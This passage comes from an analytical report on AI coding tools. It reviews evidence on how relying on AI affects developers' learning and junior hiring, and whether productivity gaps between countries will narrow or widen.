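Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
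| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations scored 69% on average, about the same as the people without AI, and took 23 minutes. The other twelve scored 33% on average and took 24 minutes. Only those who delegated everything from the start saved much time, about five minutes. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for explanations may be better or more curious programmers who would have scored well anyway.

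Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four had three years or less. Developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so using AI can reduce learning at any stage of a career when the material is new. Juniors face this risk more often because more of their work is new to them, and they also let AI write more of their code.

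The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the difference lasted. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less thought from the user, but they did not test this. In two early pilots, 35% and then 25% of the participants they had told not to use AI used it anyway.

### Students who scored higher and remembered less

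*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of New South Wales experiment with beginners, which the trade press reported in October 2026. The researchers gave first-year students three short problems in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten questions from memory about the problems and their own code, and answered them again two days later.

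| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the problems | 89% | 69% |
| Memory quiz, same day | 41% | 53% |
| Memory quiz, two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the problems | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The ChatGPT group learned less during the session. Right afterward, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the other group. Both groups lost only a point or two over the two days, so the ChatGPT group did not forget faster.

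Some of the quiz questions asked about details of the student's own solution, which people remember better if they typed it themselves, so the quiz is a rough guide to how well someone can program. The ChatGPT group also spent a third less time on the problems. Bergh and colleagues chose not to adjust for this, because the tool saved that time. A student who spent the spare eight minutes on a fourth problem might have made up some of the difference. Bergh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI raised beginners' scores on Python exercises without a significant effect on what they remembered, either immediately or a week later.

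### Results from whole courses

The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues covers 23 studies published up to the end of 2025, of which 14 measured productivity and 10 measured learning (one measured both). AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations on average (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58), which would lift an average programmer above about 63% of those working without AI. Learning, measured by exam scores, rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but the confidence interval (−0.18 to 0.47) includes zero.

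The estimated effect on learning depends on whether students could use AI in the exam. In the three studies that allowed it, students taught with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the others, but these scores partly reflect what the AI can do. In the remaining studies, the estimate was −0.06, which is close to zero.

Maier and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity gain between studies of students, of experienced developers and of mixed groups (p = 0.14). With only 16 estimates across the three groups, they could have detected only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that juniors and seniors gain equally. The learning studies covered only school pupils and university students, whose results did not differ significantly either.

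The pooled learning estimate is much less alarming than the result of Anthropic's trial, in which the AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower. The most likely reason is that the trial was a single session in which participants were trying to finish quickly, while most of the pooled studies followed longer courses. Over a term, students have many chances to make up for an exercise where they learned little, and teachers can build AI into the lessons.

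The effects of relying heavily on AI may accumulate outside programming. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, describes a study of more than 26,000 Chinese high-school students. Programming students at least get an error message when they misunderstand something, which may protect them a little.

### AI as a tutor

The harm seems to come from letting AI do the thinking, which a student can avoid. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who put more of their own effort into the middle stage improved more. Once the researchers accounted for effort and starting ability, how often participants asked for help did not predict their improvement. Juniors' greater use of AI therefore does not by itself show that they are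 learning less.

The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* describes a trial in which 275 students used ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld full solutions, or web search without AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the task than the web search group, but neither differed significantly from it in understanding.

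AI can also help developers start work they would otherwise have avoided. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents said they used AI to learn new technologies, and one interviewee was more willing to try tools that he or she barely understood. Many also found that using AI made it harder to understand a new technology properly. Trying more tools gives juniors more to learn from, but in the *Science* study only senior developers tried more new combinations of libraries when they used AI.

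### Whether the tests measure skills that still matter

A quiz without AI tests what developers can do without it, and few now work that way. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this objection. They left out questions on writing code because anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search, but kept debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to supervise AI. InfoQ (2026) reports another objection, from the writer Tom Smykowski, that the trial measured how people learn a new library and shows little about programming ability in general.

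How much the lost learning matters depends on how long AI's code will need human checking. A junior who never learned to debug will lack much of what makes a senior developer valuable today if the code still needs checking in ten years, but will have lost little if agents become reliable enough to check their own work. The trials can't show which will happen, because they used GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5, which were well behind the best models by the time the results came out.

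Some employers are directly teaching juniors to check code. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Adrian Harwood, who leads research software engineering at the University of Manchester. Harwood never gives a junior a project to do alone, and senior colleagues review juniors' AI-written code and explain its faults. Harwood calls this teaching them "how to police the tool". It takes up seniors' time, which is already scarce in many teams.

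### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Juniors also learn on the job, but employers have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work language models could speed up or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

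Employers achieved this by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms instead of occupations, using the online résumés of 65 million American workers. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from early 2023, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Again, most of the fall came from slower hiring. In advertisements for junior jobs, adopting firms also began to leave out tasks that AI can do.

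Both studies cover many occupations, but the pattern is similar in software. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (2026) reports that American job postings for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that software listings were recovering by October 2026, led by senior and AI-related roles.

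### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back around the same time. Either could have reduced junior hiring even without AI, because firms find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss people. Sweden's central bank raised rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared, which lets researchers separate the two events. An article in ProMarket used this gap to study Swedish job advertisements and found little evidence that ChatGPT had affected them.

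The American data fit the interest-rate explanation less well. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left that figure unchanged. Some work that is very sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, is barely exposed to AI. But the sensitivity estimates cover workers of all ages, and young workers may react differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms had responded more strongly to past surprises in monetary policy.

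Over-hiring also does not fully explain the decline. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022, so adopters had not hired unusually many juniors. In the ADP data, employment in exposed occupations relative to others was back to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and then fell below it.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point fall shrinks to 9 points. With all their adjustments, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates in general, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

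The timing of the decline also makes it harder to attribute to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that it began before ChatGPT, and they warn that blaming AI could lead to the wrong remedies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen concede in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the fall becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger find a fall from early 2023, when AI could do much less of a junior's job. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. If that is right and the firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the jobs could return.

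AI has probably reduced junior hiring since 2024, when the tools had improved and interest rates were no longer rising. The earlier decline is harder to attribute to AI, and none of these estimates reliably measures AI's share.

### Who remains among the juniors

Changes in hiring can alter the measured productivity gap even if AI has no effect on anyone's work. Suppose a company would normally hire ten juniors, who would merge between 1 and 10 pull requests a week, with an average of 5.5. Its seniors merge 11. If it hires only eight juniors and turns away the two weakest, the juniors' average rises to 6.5, and the ratio of senior to junior output falls from 2 to 1.7. Anyone who compared the company's juniors and seniors before and after it introduced AI would see skill compression.

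Companies can't rank applicants that accurately, so the real shift would be smaller and could even be in the opposite direction. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a larger decline among juniors from mid-ranking universities than among those from the most and least prestigious ones. Promotions of juniors also rose slightly at adopting firms. If the best juniors become seniors sooner, the average among the remaining juniors falls.

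Juniors may also be more experienced than they used to be. Fortune (2026) reports that employers are asking for more years of work experience, especially in technology. With fewer new recruits, a larger share of the people in junior jobs will have been there for some time. A study that defines juniors by job level would then be comparing less experienced people in 2022 with more experienced people in 2026.

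A randomised trial avoids this problem for its participants, but its result applies only to the juniors whom the company hired. If weaker juniors gain most from AI, a trial in 2026 would find a smaller gain among juniors than the same trial in 2022, even with the same tool. Public GitHub data may be skewed in the opposite direction, because people who can't find a job may publish projects there to impress employers. Newcomers on GitHub could then become less experienced while juniors in companies become more experienced.

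Selection can also hide a loss of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they had qualified for the major student contests, which forbid AI. The paper's explanation is that qualification selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Employers who forbid AI in interviews may select the same kind of people, and a study of their hires would then find little sign that AI had harmed learning.

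The effects on senior developers will take longer to appear. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, notes that today's entry-level workers are tomorrow's senior leaders, so the full effects of hiring fewer of them may not show for years. Developers with eight years' experience in 2026 started around 2018. Those with eight years' experience in 2032 will have started around 2024, when first jobs were scarcer. Part of any difference in output between the two groups will reflect who was able to get a first job.

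## Historical evidence and projections: whether the gaps narrow as use spreads

Developers who start work in the next few years will have AI tools from their first day, as will most developers in poorer countries. The history of earlier technologies only partly supports the common expectation that productivity gaps will then shrink because nobody will have a head start. New inventions reached poorer countries with shorter and shorter delays, but people there continued to use them much less than people in richer countries did.

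### How earlier technologies spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. The average country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. Differences in adoption timing account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person across countries. An earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) found that two sets of unusually fast-growing economies, Japan from the late nineteenth century and the East Asian "Tigers" after 1950, cut their adoption lags sharply as they caught up.

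A country can get a technology late, or it can get it on time and use it little. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated these for 25 technologies in 139 countries, from mechanical spindles (1779) to the internet (1983). For each technology they fitted a curve which, leaving out the adjustments for income and for each decade, looks like this:

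log(use) = a + b × t + c × log(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The numbers b and c are the same in every country. The last term grows more slowly over time, four times as fast after five years as after twenty. How quickly a country's curve flattens therefore indicates when the technology arrived, and the height of the curve, a, indicates how intensively the country uses it. Intensity here combines how many producers use the technology with how much each of them uses it, so for AI coding tools it would cover both adoption and intensity per user.

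The table shows the trends that Comin and Mestieri's estimates imply. "Western" follows a standard historical grouping of 17 rich countries, including Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Use elsewhere, as a share of Western use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The delay between new technologies reaching the West and reaching the rest of the world shrank from 42 years to less than four, while the difference in how much the two groups used them grew. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends would have multiplied the income gap between the groups by 2.9 from 1820 to 2000, compared with an actual increase by a factor of 3.9. Slow arrival contributed most to the widening gap in the nineteenth century, and low use in the twentieth.

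Average use outside the West is reportedly 47% of the Western level, which is higher than most of the table suggests. That average seems to include Western countries, and without them it would be about 36%.

The trend in use is rough, and the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation outside the West. Some recent technologies did better than older ones. Averaged over all countries, use of cars was 27% of the Western level, compared with 55% for personal computers and 47% for the internet. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged, so their results don't show whether the same causes apply to software.

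### Why software tools might spread differently

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) repeated the exercise for the World Intellectual Property Organization in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, adding newer technologies. They found the same pattern for inventions before 1990 and the opposite for three later ones. Developing economies used 2G mobile networks at 110% of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%. They suggest that digital technologies may offer poorer countries a better chance to catch up.

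The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. All three technologies are mobile networks, and the data count the people a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage measures access rather than use, and it cannot exceed a country's whole population. For personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, Fink and colleagues still estimate average use at 43% to 50% of the level in advanced economies.

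There are better reasons to think AI coding tools could be different. Drivers needed roads and farmers needed credit to buy tractors, but a working developer already has a computer and an internet connection. The historical figures also describe whole populations, while developers are among the best-connected people in any country. Generative AI did spread quickly at first. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic at launch, about 25% a month later and about 20% after that.

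However, the tools may change faster than countries can catch up. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology close by about 4% a year, and that they closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. At 4% a year, a gap takes 17 years to halve, while code completion gave way to agents in about three years. Countries that rank high in the use of one technology also tend to rank high in the next, so each new kind of tool could give the same countries another head start.

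Recent data on AI use show a similar pattern. Anthropic (2026) reports that the 20 countries that use its Claude models most per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in its previous report. Within the United States, where prices, laws and language are much the same throughout, the top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% in six months. These figures cover one supplier and every kind of use, so they are only indirect evidence about programming.

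### A worked example with two countries

Suppose 60% of developers in country A are seniors and AI writes 29% of the code there, while in country B 30% are seniors and AI writes 12%. The shares of seniors are invented, but the shares of AI-written code are the *Science* study's figures for the United States and China at the end of 2024.

Daniotti and colleagues' estimate for seniors, 6.2% more commits at 29% use, works out to about 0.21% for each percentage point. The example treats the juniors' gain, which was not statistically significant, as zero. The gain in each country is then the share of seniors × AI use × 0.21%:

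- Country A gains 3.7%.
- Country B gains 0.8%.
- If B's use rises to 29%, B gains 1.9%.

If A and B used AI equally, A's lead would shrink by only a little over a third. B would need AI to write 58% of its code to match A's gain.

The company trials lead to a different result. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot raised pull requests by 40% for juniors who adopted it and by 7% for seniors. If half of all developers in both countries adopt it, A gains about 10% and B about 15%. If only a third of B's developers adopted it, B would still match A's 10% gain.

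When use is equal, the result depends on a single comparison:

A's gain − B's gain = (A's share of seniors − B's share of seniors) × (senior gain − junior gain)

With the *Science* estimates, A gains 1.9 percentage points more than B (0.3 × 6.2). With the Microsoft estimates, B gains 5 points more than A (0.3 × [20 − 3.5]). The 20 and 3.5 are half of 40% and 7%, because half of the developers adopt. The wide confidence interval at Microsoft gives a range from A gaining 1.5 points more to B gaining 11 points more.

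This is an illustration, not a forecast. Its most important assumption, still untested, is that effects measured mainly among Americans carry over to other countries. It also assumes that juniors and seniors in each country use AI equally, that gains rise in proportion to use, and that one person's AI use doesn't add to a colleague's reviewing. The 3.7% and the 10% are not comparable, because the two sets of estimates measure different things and define junior and senior differently.

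The example also assumes that juniors and seniors produced the same amount before AI. If seniors produced twice as much, then at equal use A would gain 4.7% and B 2.9% with the *Science* estimates, and A would gain 8% and B 12% with the Microsoft estimates. The direction of the gap does not change in either case.

Neither version changes a large existing gap by much. If A's developers initially produced twice as much as B's, the ratio would rise to 2.06 with the original *Science* figures or fall to 1.91 with the Microsoft ones.

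Within a country, too, wider use enlarges whatever difference in effect already exists between juniors and seniors.

### Whether practice helps latecomers catch up

These effects could change as people learn to use the tools. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the purpose and the country.

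Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and only some of the conversations were about programming. The comparison also leaves out people who tried Claude, did badly and gave up, which overstates the benefit of longer use. Early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with.

Cui and colleagues tested whether developers gained more from Copilot as they learned to use it, but could not confirm this. When they compared adopters with other developers, the gain in pull requests was 2% in the first three months and 11% afterwards. When they used only the random assignment, the gain was 32% in both periods, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points.

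Even if practice explained the whole 4-point difference in success rates, countries that adopted AI later would not stay behind for long. Suppose 70% of country A's users have at least six months' experience, compared with 30% of B's. A's average success rate would be 1.6 points higher, and that lead would disappear as B's users gained experience. The lead would last only if people kept improving for years, or if new tools kept making old habits useless and the same countries always got the new tools first. Within a country, practice might help juniors most, because they use AI more often.

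Daniotti and colleagues point out that earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to raise productivity, because companies had to reorganise work and train people. Their American estimates, which end in 2024, may therefore be too low for the United States and a poor guide to countries where firms reorganise at a different pace.

### Agents that need less direction, and what they cost

If agents need less direction, experience should matter less. Anthropic (2026) rated how much each session left to the AI's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in its chat and office products, and 0.53 higher for scripts and code snippets. About two-thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat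 but a single human instruction in Claude Code.

The delegation rating doesn't measure the quality of the result, so it can't show whether a junior's single instruction worked as well as a senior's. People also stayed more involved in more valuable work. In the chat and office products, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those about tasks from the lowest-paid third.

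Those conversations also used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Conversations that built an app used more than three times the median. A country whose developers want to hand over more valuable work will therefore pay more for it.

If heavy use of agents cost $500 a month, it would have to raise output by 5% to pay for itself for a developer earning $120,000 a year, and by 40% for one earning $15,000 in a poorer country. The second developer may have the same tool and sensibly use it much less, the pattern Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies. Cheaper models would reduce this difference.

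### The case that the gaps will narrow

The only randomised comparison of juniors and seniors at work found larger gains for juniors, and the tools have since taken over more of the work that juniors find hard. If agents become able to check their own code reliably, seniors would lose their main advantage, and the hierarchy model implies that countries with few experienced developers should then gain most.

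Giving people access to generative AI is also easier than it was for almost any earlier technology. India's rapid catch-up and East Asia's heavy use of agents suggest that late starters need not stay behind. Japan closed a technological gap within a few decades during its earlier growth.

Even if only seniors gain from AI, the gap may narrow as Country B's juniors become seniors. If B's share of seniors rises from 30% to 60% and its AI use reaches 29%, it gains the same 3.7% as A. That depends on juniors getting jobs and learning to program well while they rely on AI, and the evidence on both is worrying.

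The weakest part of this case is the trial evidence, which is imprecise and comes from code completion rather than agents.

### The case that the gaps will widen

Over two centuries, countries gained access to new technologies faster, but they did not come to use them equally. Rich countries can pay for heavier use of AI agents, their firms can afford to reorganise around the agents, and they may have more experienced developers to direct them. If experienced developers also gain more from the same amount of use, as in the *Science* study, these advantages multiply.

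Good results may also depend on the user's input. In an earlier report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and that the education level of its responses tends to match that of the user's input. Anthropic's later data show the same close link in reading level. Reading level is a poor measure of an answer's quality, and advanced questions need advanced answers. But if skilled users do get better code from the same model, giving everyone that model will not equalise what they produce.

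The absolute gap between the two example countries could grow even with the Microsoft estimates. If A's developers each merged 20 pull requests a month and B's each merged 10, those numbers would rise to 22 and about 11.5, widening the gap from 10 to about 10.5.

This argument relies on the history of machines and networks that cost far more to install than a coding tool, and on an estimate for juniors that is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Income has also been a poor predictor of recent AI use.
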